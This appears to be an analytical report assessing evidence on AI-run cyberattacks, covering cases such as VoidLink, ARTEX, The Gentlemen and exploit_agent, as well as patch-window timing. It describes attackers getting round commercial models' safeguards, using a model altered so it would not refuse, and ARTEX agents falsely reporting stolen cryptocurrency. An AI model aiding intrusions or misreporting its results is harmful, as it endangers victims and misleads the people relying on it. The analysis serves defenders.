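Check Point Research describes the recent cases as a move from state-sponsored experiments to criminal use. But Anthropic reported a criminal extortion case three months before it reported GTG-1002, the state-sponsored case. The July report adds more criminal cases, but they were not the first.

Its larger contribution is its range of sources. The two main reports of 2025 came from Anthropic and concerned its own product, so anyone who distrusted the company could dismiss both. Investigators outside Anthropic reported the other four cases in the table.

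The files from attackers' machines are especially useful because they can include what the attacker asked for. The DFIR Report could tell from the saved conversations that Claude was fixing the scanner's code, and Trend Micro could see the Mexican attacker interrupting the agent. Sysdig had no such files, and from the commands alone, an agent with a person checking each result might look the same as one that nobody was watching.

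The database theft looks like the most independent work by AI in the group, but that may be only because Sysdig had no way to see what the attacker was doing. In all three cases where investigators recovered the attacker's files, they found that a person had been choosing victims, correcting the AI or struggling with its plans.

Claude also appears in four of the five cases, and nobody has identified the model in the fifth. Attackers may prefer Claude, but attacks that use it may also be easier to find. Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds, and the Bissa attacker's Claude conversations were saved on the server that investigators later discovered.

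### Which cases fit the definition

GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach fit Check Point's definition of AI as an operator. The database theft fits too, at least in its last two minutes, if Clark is right that an agent composed the commands. In the FortiGate campaign, AI clearly assisted throughout and may have acted as an operator in some networks, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it ran by itself. Bissa Scanner doesn't fit, because conventional software carried out the break-ins.

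None of the five is known to be a fully automated attack. In four of them, people directed the work between the goal and the result. In the database theft, nobody outside the attacker's side knows what, if anything, a person did, and the 48-minute pause was easily long enough for someone to step in. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported a case that Google classed as fully automated, but not until November, four months after Check Point's report.

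## Whether attackers still need skill

People directed the work in at least four of the five intrusions, but directing an agent may take much less skill than breaking in by hand. In Check Point's July press release, Lotem Finkelstein said that the expertise barrier between capable attackers and everyone else "is disappearing". In his introduction to the report, he described it more mildly as "compressing steadily". In the technical pages, Check Point Research writes that attacks now take a fraction of the expertise they once did. It also writes that AI speeds up a skilled attacker without replacing human judgement.

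Some of this disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that a beginner with AI can now do what used to take an expert, and the second is that an expert with AI can now do what used to take a team. If the first is true, many more people can become attackers. If only the second is true, about the same number of attackers can each do more damage. Check Point's most impressive example supports only the second claim.

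### VoidLink

VoidLink is a command-and-control framework for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. Check Point's researchers found the first samples in December 2025. The program identified which cloud company's machine it was running on and became stealthier when it detected security software. It came with 37 add-ons for tasks such as collecting passwords and erasing traces.

Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, credited the program to several developers with "a high level of technical expertise". A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gave a very different account. The developer had left source code and planning documents in a folder on a server open to anyone. The plans described three teams working for up to 30 weeks, which fitted the researchers' first impression, but the researchers had watched the program grow much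 faster than that. They concluded that an AI model had written the plans, that the three teams didn't exist, and that one person had probably run the project with TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The July report repeats that last conclusion without the "probably".

The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December, a week later, describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines (the July report gives the time as "under a week"). That is about 12,500 lines a day, more than anyone can write or even read carefully. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found signs of "minimal human review" in the finished program, including debugging messages and numbered phase labels. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* notes that experienced malware developers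 usually remove such traces.

The developer began by describing the project to the AI, which turned the description into a design, a schedule, coding rules and tests that each part had to pass. The agent then wrote the program in stages, each ending with working code that the developer could test before adjusting the plan and moving on. When Check Point's researchers gave the recovered documents to a model in the same tool, it began producing code that closely resembled VoidLink.

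### How much the developer had to know

Check Point Research concluded in its January-February digest that the developer had "deep security knowledge" and a disciplined way of working. The AI wrote most of the malware's 30-week engineering plan, so the plan is weaker evidence of skill than what the developer supplied: general guidelines, a file that probably outlined the design, and a small existing program to build on. Supplying these required knowing what such a framework needs. The choice of method also points to an experienced programmer, although anyone can learn it from ordinary software development.

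Two other companies examined VoidLink's code and reached somewhat different views of its developer. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published before Check Point revealed the planning documents, put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80 percent. It concluded that a skilled developer had most likely provided the design and security expertise and used AI for the routine parts. Its reasons included precise technical comments in Chinese and a deep knowledge of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

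Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* takes comments in the same part of the program as a sign of AI, because many of them explain things no kernel programmer would need explained. Elastic had obtained a larger collection of source files, including about ten versions of a component that hides network connections. Each version improved a little on the last, as if someone had tried it on a real machine, told the model what went wrong and asked for a fix. Elastic concluded that a person who understands the concepts but can't program a kernel could now produce software of this kind.

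Elastic's explanation is more convincing, because Sysdig didn't have the development history, and a model can also write precise comments in Chinese. If Elastic is right, the developer needed to know what a hidden program should do and how to tell whether it worked, but not how to write it. That takes less skill, but still more than nearly anyone outside the field has.

VoidLink also probably wasn't built from nothing in a week. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found victims of VoidLink from September 2025, two months before the first planning document. Talos thinks those attacks used version 1.0 and that Check Point's documents describe version 2.0. If so, the developer spent that week rewriting an existing tool and could use the lessons of the first version. Talos also believes that the group using VoidLink has been active since 2019, and it saw no sign that the group used AI during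 its intrusions. It couldn't rule out that the attacks were authorised security tests. These findings make VoidLink a poor example of what a newcomer could do, though they don't change who wrote the code.

### The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen is a ransomware group that rents its software to other criminals. In May 2026, someone leaked part of its internal chats. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes how the group's administrator used AI to build the rental service's control panel in three days. He told the others that they still had to understand what they were doing and be able to correct the code. The security company KELA reports the same warning in *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), its own analysis of the chats.

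The panel, which affiliates use to generate their own copies of the ransomware, is mostly ordinary business software. A web developer could have built something similar without AI, but more slowly. Members also used AI to look things up. The administrator told affiliates to ask a model how FortiGate firewalls work internally instead of asking in the group's channel. This saved experienced members time and let less experienced ones get an answer without finding someone who knew it.

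The intrusions still look like skilled human work. About nine people divided the work of finding a way in, disabling security software, moving through the network and negotiating. When one member proposed having a model sort through stolen data, he admitted, "I have no idea how to do that". According to Check Point, the administrator had worked for Qilin, a larger ransomware group, before starting his own.

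His warning is good evidence because he was giving colleagues practical advice in private and had nothing to sell them. But he was already an expert, so he could see the model's mistakes and may have overestimated how much they would matter to someone who only needed a working panel.

The July report calls The Gentlemen "an ordinary, mid-tier criminal group" and treats it as a sign of what average criminals can do with AI. But Check Point Research's own May article ranks it second among ransomware services by number of published victims, with about 332 in the first five months of 2026. The group's results therefore show how AI helps some of the most successful ransomware criminals, which is much less surprising.

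### An attacker who left the coding to AI

A case that the July report doesn't mention offers better support for Finkelstein. TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published by Trend Micro, draws on 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who worked with Google's Gemini agent between 19 March and 21 April 2026. He controlled eight computers in a dental clinic but never typed commands to them himself. He asked the agent in plain Russian which ones were online or what files the doctor's computer held, and it issued the commands to find out.

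On 23 March he had to move his control server because security software had begun blocking the old one. He told the agent in one line to study a migration guide that AI had helped prepare. The agent set up the new server, fixed two connection errors and had it running in six minutes. But the infected computers didn't reconnect, and the agent later found that the old server was still taking some of their traffic. He did none of the debugging, and the computers were back two hours and forty minutes after he started, including a break he took.

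TrendAI says that he did 11 percent of the work, but that figure is his share of the text in the logs. Like Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent, it doesn't show who made the important choices. TrendAI also estimates that the AI did all of the coding and 90 percent of the diagnosis, and concludes that a criminal business "no longer depends on skill and experience".

That goes too far. The software was simple, and TrendAI thinks an experienced developer could have written it within a day. The logs show what the man didn't do, but he may have been able to do some of it, and he already had a working botnet (a network of hijacked computers) when the logs begin. His failures are more revealing. He tried to get into a company with stolen passwords, but the attempt failed when the session grew so long that the model lost track. When the agent refused to build a self-spreading program, he gave up and moved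 on. A more capable attacker would have had other ways to continue.

The attacker in the FortiGate campaign had the same problem. They got through hundreds of badly protected devices but stalled whenever a plan failed. In both cases, AI let someone without much technical skill attack easy targets but didn't get them past serious obstacles. A model that keeps track of its work for longer would remove some of those obstacles, and newer models have improved quickly, so the failures of spring 2026 may not reliably show what such a person can do now.

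### Three ways to get a model

Criminals also need access to a model that will help them, and getting it can itself take skill. Check Point Research describes three ways to get access and ranks them by how much criminals use them.

Most attackers use a mainstream commercial service such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, with their own account or a stolen one. These services offer the most capable models, but their safeguards hinder attacks and the provider may close the account. Attackers still get round the safeguards, and they tend to favour whichever service has the weakest ones.

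A second group runs open models, which anyone can download, on its own machines, outside any provider's control. The July report ranks this approach low because such models make more mistakes and need expensive hardware. The evidence comes largely from criminal forums in early 2026, where Check Point Research found users quoting costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and a seller of hacking tools who called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Some of the models discussed dated from 2023, so their age may explain part of the disappointment.

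The third route is to buy access to a service built for crime, such as WormGPT. These services became popular but lost their reputation because buyers found them technically weak. Someone later broke into WormGPT and exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. The remaining users are mostly low-skilled, according to the July report, so the people who most need a model's help have been paying for some of the worst ones.

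The low ranking of open models now looks out of date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since found attackers pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop. Many companies run open models on their own computers and sell access, so a criminal can use one without buying hardware or knowing how to set it up. This doesn't clearly fit any of Check Point's three routes, even though one of its own examples works that way. The British finding contradicts the idea that open models are of little use to criminals, but it doesn't show that many criminals have learned to run them.

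The Gentlemen's chats already showed signs of this in the spring. The July report says the group's real question was which commercial tool had the weakest safeguards. KELA reports that members also discussed open models. One recommended a model that had been altered so it wouldn't refuse requests, and another suggested renting computing power to run an open model over hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They hadn't managed to do that, more because they lacked the knowledge than because they lacked the money, and AI is getting better at supplying that kind of knowledge.

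### Ready-made tools

Some criminals avoid the problem by buying a product with AI built in. Check Point Research's main example is EvilTokens, a service for stealing money through email fraud. Its fake login pages imitate companies such as Adobe and DocuSign and give the buyer access to a victim's Microsoft email account. AI models then do much of the work, according to Check Point Research's March-April digest. One reads up to 5,000 of the victim's emails and picks out bank details, payment deadlines and who reports to whom. Another drafts a request for money in the victim's style. A third translates the stolen emails for criminals who don't read English.

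Suppose the victim is the finance manager of a building firm that is due to pay a supplier on Friday. A fraudster working by hand would have to find that payment among thousands of messages, work out who approves it, and write to the right person in a believable tone. An EvilTokens customer gets the payment details, the names and a finished draft. The service can also put a fake meeting about the payment in someone's calendar, so the request seems expected. The seller has already chosen the models and dealt with their safeguards. The first two are open models from Meta's Llama family, hosted by a company called Groq.

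Bluekit, another phishing product, has an AI assistant that builds fake login pages for more than 40 services. ATHR uses AI voices to call people and try to get their passwords and one-time login codes, so a buyer doesn't need to be persuasive or have a team of callers.

Long before these AI products, criminals could rent phishing kits and ransomware without knowing how to write them. AI can also do things that rented tools couldn't easily do, such as read a stranger's correspondence or hold a conversation. This is the strongest evidence that a beginner can now do what used to take practice. But all three products are for deceiving people and stealing logins, and none moves through a company's network, so they don't support Finkelstein's claim that AI now runs operations that once needed a skilled team of intruders. Check Point Research gives no figures for how many customers the products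 have or how often the frauds succeed. Products such as ARTEX may help beginners carry out intrusions, as EvilTokens helps them commit fraud, but criminals have only recently adopted ARTEX.

### Which skills still matter

Programming skill has lost the most value for attackers. An attacker who knows what a tool should do can now have AI write, install and repair it without knowing the programming language, and can ask a model about equipment they have never seen. Writing a good fraudulent email in a foreign language has also become easy. It is fair to describe the skill barrier to these tasks as "disappearing."

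Judging the results is harder to delegate to AI. Someone still has to notice when a model reports a success that didn't happen, or when code that passes its tests will fail on a victim's machine. This skill matters a great deal against a well-defended network, where a clumsy attempt sets off an alarm, but it may not matter against a badly protected one, since the attacker can try again or pick another victim.

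Choosing victims and getting paid also take experience. KELA found members of The Gentlemen reasoning that a utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, because an interruption would hurt the utility more. The group put a lot of effort into turning ransoms into cash without leaving a trail, and relied on people it knew for this. A model can advise on both tasks, but it can't supply contacts who will carry the money.

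AI also hasn't made attackers careful. VoidLink's developer and the lone operator in Mexico both produced work that looked like a professional team's, but they made the beginner's mistake of leaving files on servers that others could reach.

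## How fast a disclosed flaw becomes an attack

In its July press release, Check Point says the "vulnerability window has collapsed from days to hours", because AI can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit within hours. But writing an exploit is only one step between disclosure and attack, so doing it faster doesn't shorten the time defenders have to patch by the same amount.

### From disclosure to attack

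A software maker usually discloses a flaw by publishing a notice with a fix. Attackers learn from the notice which product to look at, and from the fix roughly where the flaw is. An attacker compares the old code with the new, works out what the change prevents, writes an exploit and tests it on a private copy. The attacker then has to find machines that still run the old version, try the exploit on them, deal with those set up differently, and use the access. Meanwhile, every organisation with the product has to hear about the flaw, find its affected machines, check that the fix doesn't break anything, and install it.

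AI helps most with understanding the fix and writing the exploit, because agents are good at repeatedly reading, running and correcting code. It helps less with finding targets, which conventional software such as Bissa Scanner already does quickly.

Attackers use AI on disclosed flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google's researchers thought managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. They did not report how soon after disclosure each exploit was ready, or whether the group used them.

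Finding unknown flaws is separate from exploiting disclosed ones. A criminal who finds an unknown flaw can attack before a fix exists, which leaves defenders no patch window. When a researcher finds and reports one, the window opens only when the maker discloses it. A model that finds thousands of flaws for researchers therefore gives administrators many more fixes to install, even if attackers get no faster at exploiting each flaw.

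### Measured times to exploitation

Check Point Research's July report gives no measurements of how long it takes for a disclosed flaw to be used in an attack. As evidence that this time is shrinking, Check Point cites what AI models can do and how governments have responded.

The best-known measurements come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), it calculated the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation, leaving out extreme values. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. ChatGPT was available by 2023, but agents that could write and test an exploit by themselves were not. So before such agents existed, the average had already fallen to the "days" that Check Point reports.

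Long before that, some attacks came within hours of a flaw's disclosure. In October 2014, the maintainers of Drupal, a program for running websites, fixed a serious flaw. They later told users to assume that attackers had broken into any site not updated within seven hours of the announcement.

A more recent figure comes from *CISA BOD 26-04*, a blog post by Action1, which sells patching software. It reports that among flaws with publicly available exploits, attackers exploited 28.3 percent within 24 hours of disclosure. Where an exploit was public from the start, attackers didn't have to write one, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast they can write exploits. The figure may also date from early 2025, because VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, published the same percentage for the first quarter of that year. But VulnCheck's figure was a share of flaws newly reported as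 exploited, a much smaller group than all flaws with a public exploit.

Neither Mandiant's average nor the 28.3 percent separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Mandiant's average also covers only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a minority. It measures how quickly attackers exploit the flaws they choose, so an administrator can't use it to predict whether or when the next flaw will be exploited.

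Attackers also exploit old flaws. ComplianceHub looked at seven flaws that the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 and 26 August 2026. Two were eleven years old and another was seven. The government added a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use to manage traffic to their applications, eight weeks after Citrix fixed it.

Attackers can wait that long because many organisations are slow to install fixes. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

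Suppose attackers used to need five days to exploit a certain kind of flaw and now need six hours. A company that takes 43 days to install the fix used to be exposed for 38 days and is now exposed for nearly 43, a proportionally small increase. A company that installs it in two days used to be safe and is now exposed for 42 hours. The change hurts organisations that patch quickly the most, because their speed used to protect them.

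### What the Mythos Preview figures measure

Check Point Research's main example of AI's ability to find and exploit flaws is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Those organisations use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. Check Point Research says in its July report that the model autonomously found more than 10,000 serious zero-days "across every major operating system and browser" in its first month and produced a working exploit at the first attempt in about 83 percent of cases.

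Check Point Research's first number is real, but the report pairs it with a description of a different set of flaws. The number comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, which reports that about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found about 400 of them in its own systems. The phrase about every major operating system and browser comes from the launch announcement of 7 April, also called *Project Glasswing*, where it describes an earlier group of "thousands" of zero-days that Anthropic had found itself, nearly all of them without human steering.

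Anthropic has not published a check of the partners' 10,000 findings, but it has published one for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws there as high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

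The 83 percent figure matches Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym and is unrelated to those discoveries. CyberGym is an academic test with 1,507 tasks taken from real open-source projects. Each task describes a known weakness, and the model gets one attempt to reproduce it. Reproducing a flaw may only require making a program crash, while an exploit has to give the attacker something useful, such as control of the machine.

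*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another test by Anthropic, in which the model looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds but took full control of only ten programs.

Carlini and colleagues also provide better evidence for Check Point's claim than the figures Check Point chose. They gave the model 100 known flaws in Linux. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Of the two exploits they describe in detail, one took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and the other took just under a day and cost less than $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

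"Days to hours" therefore fairly describes the change in exploit writing in these examples, although Anthropic picked them to show the model at its best. Both exploits also require an attacker already on the machine and a permission that most well-protected machines switch off. They would help an intruder gain full control after getting in, but wouldn't let anyone break in from the internet.

The model also improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Other leading models that Cloudflare ran through the same set-up found many of the same flaws but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged the model much better than its predecessors at writing exploits but was unsure how far it had advanced at finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's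 own testing, the model's ability to build complete attacks worried staff most. The relevant number for the patch window is therefore the time it takes to write an exploit, which the count of 10,000 discoveries doesn't measure.

Those discoveries do create another problem for defenders. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. That was partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Each published fix also starts a race between administrators trying to install it and attackers trying to exploit the flaw. Check Point Research is right that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to reviewing and installing fixes.

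When the July report came out, criminals were not supposed to have access to Mythos Preview, so the model's results showed what attackers might soon be able to do. Anthropic still vets users who want fewer restrictions on its most capable models for this work. In October, it opened an expanded programme for qualifying security professionals that includes a later version, Mythos 5.1.

### Google's AI-assisted zero-day

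Check Point Research also cites a case of criminals having their own exploit. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several well-known criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix.

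Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script contained textbook-style explanatory notes, neat formatting, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write only the code. Google's argument that a model helped find the flaw is more indirect. The programmer had built a mistaken exception into the login rules, and language models are better than older testing tools at noticing that kind of contradiction.

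Check Point Research accurately describes the exploit as "built for mass exploitation", but it has no known victims. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the exploit. The exploit defeated only the second check, so an attacker also needed a valid username and password for every target. Stolen passwords are easy to buy, but needing one for each machine makes mass exploitation much harder.

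The criminals had the exploit before anyone had disclosed the flaw, so the case doesn't support the claim about days and hours. But it shows that faster patching can't protect against every AI-assisted attack.

### What the American and Indian deadlines require

Both governments that Check Point cites named AI as a reason for acting. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding order to civilian federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets deadlines according to four questions:

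- Can people reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Check Point Research writes that the three days run from "disclosure", which is wrong for these flaws. They meet the second criterion only once CISA has listed them as exploited, which can happen weeks or years after disclosure. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA's accompanying guidance advises agencies to install critical fixes within 24 hours of the listing and spend the remaining time investigating.

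The deadline therefore doesn't measure the patch window, because attackers are already using the flaw when the countdown starts. VulnCheck, which sells earlier warnings, says evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before CISA lists a flaw.

CISA is also more cautious about AI than Check Point, writing in its announcement that AI "may further narrow" the time between a fix and an attack (CISA, 2026). The order speeds up only some patching. At one large agency, CISA found that only 1 percent of flaws would fall under the three-day deadline, while 60 percent could wait until the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reported. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

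Agencies did not yet have to follow the new deadlines when Check Point published its report. The requirement takes effect on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services.

Check Point's 12-hour figure comes from guidance that India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, published on 25 May. Check Point's press release refers to "mandated remediation timelines", while its July report says that CERT-In was "advising" organisations.

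The report is right. Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* says that CERT-In "urged" organisations to act and called the 12 hours an "indicative" expectation. The Hacker News (2026) uses "requiring" but adds that the deadline applies where "feasible", which leaves the decision largely to each organisation. The press release combined India's short deadline with the legal force of the American order.

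The guidance's 12-hour deadline applies only to critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and an organisation can meet it by containing a flaw instead of fixing it. If a hospital learns at midnight that its appointment server has such a flaw, it can disconnect the server by morning and install the fix two days later, after testing it.

CERT-In was firmer than CISA about the cause, writing that AI-assisted exploitation "reduces the time required" to find and use flaws. Officials in both countries expect faster attacks, but they based their deadlines on what they consider prudent, so Check Point can't use those deadlines as evidence of how fast attacks have become.

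### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. On 21 October 2026, three months after Check Point's report, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

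By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

At least one attacker therefore had a working exploit within five days. The exploit may have been ready within hours, since a decoy records only the time an attack arrives. By the fifth day there was no known widespread harm, even though a working exploit existed, the product was very widely used and publicity was worldwide. That counts against Carlini and colleagues' claim in April that the time needed to write an exploit is "the only thing standing between disclosure and mass exploitation".

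An exploit that works on a decoy, which is built to be easy to break into, may still fail on real sites. These run different versions and settings, and some sit behind filters that block suspicious requests. Bissa Scanner got into fewer than one in a thousand of the sites it scanned, presumably because most of the others didn't run the vulnerable software or had already fixed it.

Five days is also a short time to notice quiet thefts. Bissa Scanner ran for months before investigators described it, so the lack of reports by 26 October doesn't prove attackers had reached only a few sites.

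The alarm probably prevented some attacks by making administrators hurry, and sites that limited access were harder to reach while their staff installed the fixes. Many flaws get no such publicity. An attacker who built an exploit just as quickly for an obscure file-transfer program might have weeks before most of its users heard that they needed to update.

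## How common AI-run attacks are

Check Point Research's July 2026 report describes five intrusions, with AI as an operator in two or three of them. It gives no estimate of how many other intrusions AI agents have carried out, or what share of all intrusions AI agents carry out.

### Why the July report has no rate

Check Point Research does give rates for other things, such as the share of employees' prompts that put sensitive data at risk. It can calculate that share because its products inspect the prompts and can count both the risky ones and the total. But telemetry from a break-in seldom shows whether a person or an AI agent chose the commands. To calculate AI's share of intrusions, Check Point would have to decide this for each case in a large set.

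Check Point's rival Sophos is better placed to estimate how common AI-run attacks are, since it investigates thousands of incidents a year and has more than 625,000 customers. But Sophos found that attackers' use of AI is hard to prove and often leaves no sign in telemetry, and it thinks AI use is probably more common than any security company can show. If an investigator examined 1,000 intrusions and proved that AI played a part in 20, the true share would be at least 2 percent, but the other 980 could include hundreds more or none.

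Check Point had nevertheless called such attacks routine in May, in a blog post titled *AI attacks are no longer experimental*. The company also wrote that other attackers were "almost certainly" copying the set-up from the Mexican breach. That was a reasonable guess, and events since the summer have made it more plausible, but a few cases can't show how common such attacks are.

### Which cases come to light

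Most of the known cases came to light through attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring, so they probably don't include careful attackers. Check Point Research acknowledged in its January-February digest that this makes the true scale harder to measure.

Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) shows that learning an attacker used AI can depend on one mistake. Researchers at Rapid7, a security company, found an open web folder belonging to a cryptocurrency fraud operation. It held lists of phone numbers, fake wallet apps and the fraudster's saved prompts, which showed that the fraudster had used AI coding assistants throughout the campaign's development. If the fraudster had deleted the prompts and the command history, Rapid7 would still have found the fake apps but might never have known that AI was involved.

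The known cases are probably also more dramatic than the typical one. An account that sends an AI company several requests a second for days is easier to notice than one that asks ten questions about a firewall. Investigators then choose what to publish, and a breach of nine government bodies is more newsworthy than a break-in at a small accountancy firm. So there are probably more AI-run intrusions than anyone has counted, but most may be smaller and less dramatic than the Mexican breach.

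### Inside the ARTEX consoles

Check Point published much better evidence on 5 November 2026, in its study of ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had released this free tool in July for authorised security testing, and criminals were using it within weeks. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the user gives it a target and an objective, and a planning agent divides the objective into tasks. Other agents carry out the tasks with ordinary hacking tools and record what they find in a shared map of the target. The user can connect it to AI models from many companies.

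Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, 1,608 of which were live and open to the internet at the time of the research. Ten operators had misconfigured their systems, so anyone could read the full database, including the operator's instructions and what the agents did in response. These databases gave Check Point first-hand evidence of agents at work in attacks, which it had lacked in July.

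Gibson (2026) reports in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, an account of the study, that the operators often set a goal and left the agents to pursue it. After that, they mostly checked on progress or asked whether a target had been compromised, and occasionally changed the priorities. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operator set 292 objectives and typed nothing more. The agents exchanged or recorded 400,791 messages, about 1,370 for each objective, and reported 230 findings. The attacker in Mexico, by contrast, typed about 22 instructions a day.

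That campaign was fully automated in the ordinary sense, but it earned the attacker nothing. Agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency when they hadn't, a mistake that a person would have caught by checking the wallet. Anthropic reported similar false successes in 2025. Still, the agents on these ten systems did achieve serious compromises, such as taking control of servers and obtaining passwords for cloud accounts. In one case, they found a way to attack organisations through a supplier and carried it out without being told to.

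Operators may step in more often than the ten consoles suggest. The ten are fewer than 1 percent of the 1,608 that were live, and they belonged to people careless enough to leave their databases open. These people mostly targeted cryptocurrency services, gambling sites and payment companies. A spy agency using ARTEX against one ministry would have more reason to check each step.

### Why installations are not attacks

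The count of 1,608 live ARTEX systems doesn't measure how many attackers there are or how many organisations they attack. ARTEX is a testing tool, and many of the people who install it are researchers or professional testers with permission to attack the networks they choose. Others may install it and never attack anything. The count also misses systems behind firewalls or on private networks, and Check Point thinks there are many of these. One installation can be used to attack many organisations.

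A newer count has the same problem. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that research linked to the security company Intezer found 8,427 exposed control panels between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October, and about 4,200 were online in the last week of the count. The researchers counted internet addresses, and half the panels stayed reachable for eight days or less. Someone who moved to a new server every eight days after the withdrawal would therefore appear in the total six times.

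The two counts are also hard to reconcile. The Hacker News reports 900 to 1,300 new panels a week after 8 October, which implies at least 4,400 by the time Check Point published its figure of 2,557. Check Point may have stopped counting some weeks earlier, or it may have used a method that finds fewer panels.

These figures are better evidence of growth. In August, fewer than ten new panels appeared each week. Publicity about ARTEX must have attracted curious researchers as well as criminals. The number of attackers may therefore not have risen a hundredfold, but it very likely rose.

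Investigators have also connected ARTEX to actual victims. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026) summarises an FBI alert of 13 November about operations since August. The victims included banks, government bodies, defence companies and healthcare providers. Attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people in South Korea. They also broke into ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data, and gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. An organisation that counts break-ins would record the ConnectWise breach as one attack, while one that counts affected customers could record thousands, even if the attackers opened only a few of the accounts.

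The term "full automation" also needs careful reading. Cisco Talos researchers write that they have seen tools of this kind automate the entire attack chain, but in the same article they predict that the tools will "most likely" go on to include autonomous lateral movement and data theft. Those are two of the main stages of an intrusion, so the researchers apparently meant a shorter chain that ends soon after entry.

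### Google's exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system it calls exploit_agent. Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers used it for the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, according to Otto in CyberScoop.

The system exploits the patch window, the time between a fix's release and its installation. It continuously compares the code of popular web software before and after each fix, infers which flaw the fix removed, then writes and runs an exploit, all without a person's approval. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, adds that the system could use several leading commercial models as well as models on the attackers' own machines. A person still had to set it up, and the settings file included a comment in Russian showing where to enter the access keys.

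Google found it on an exposed server, as often happens in these cases. The server also held data from victims, which seemed to be mostly French media, entertainment and education websites.

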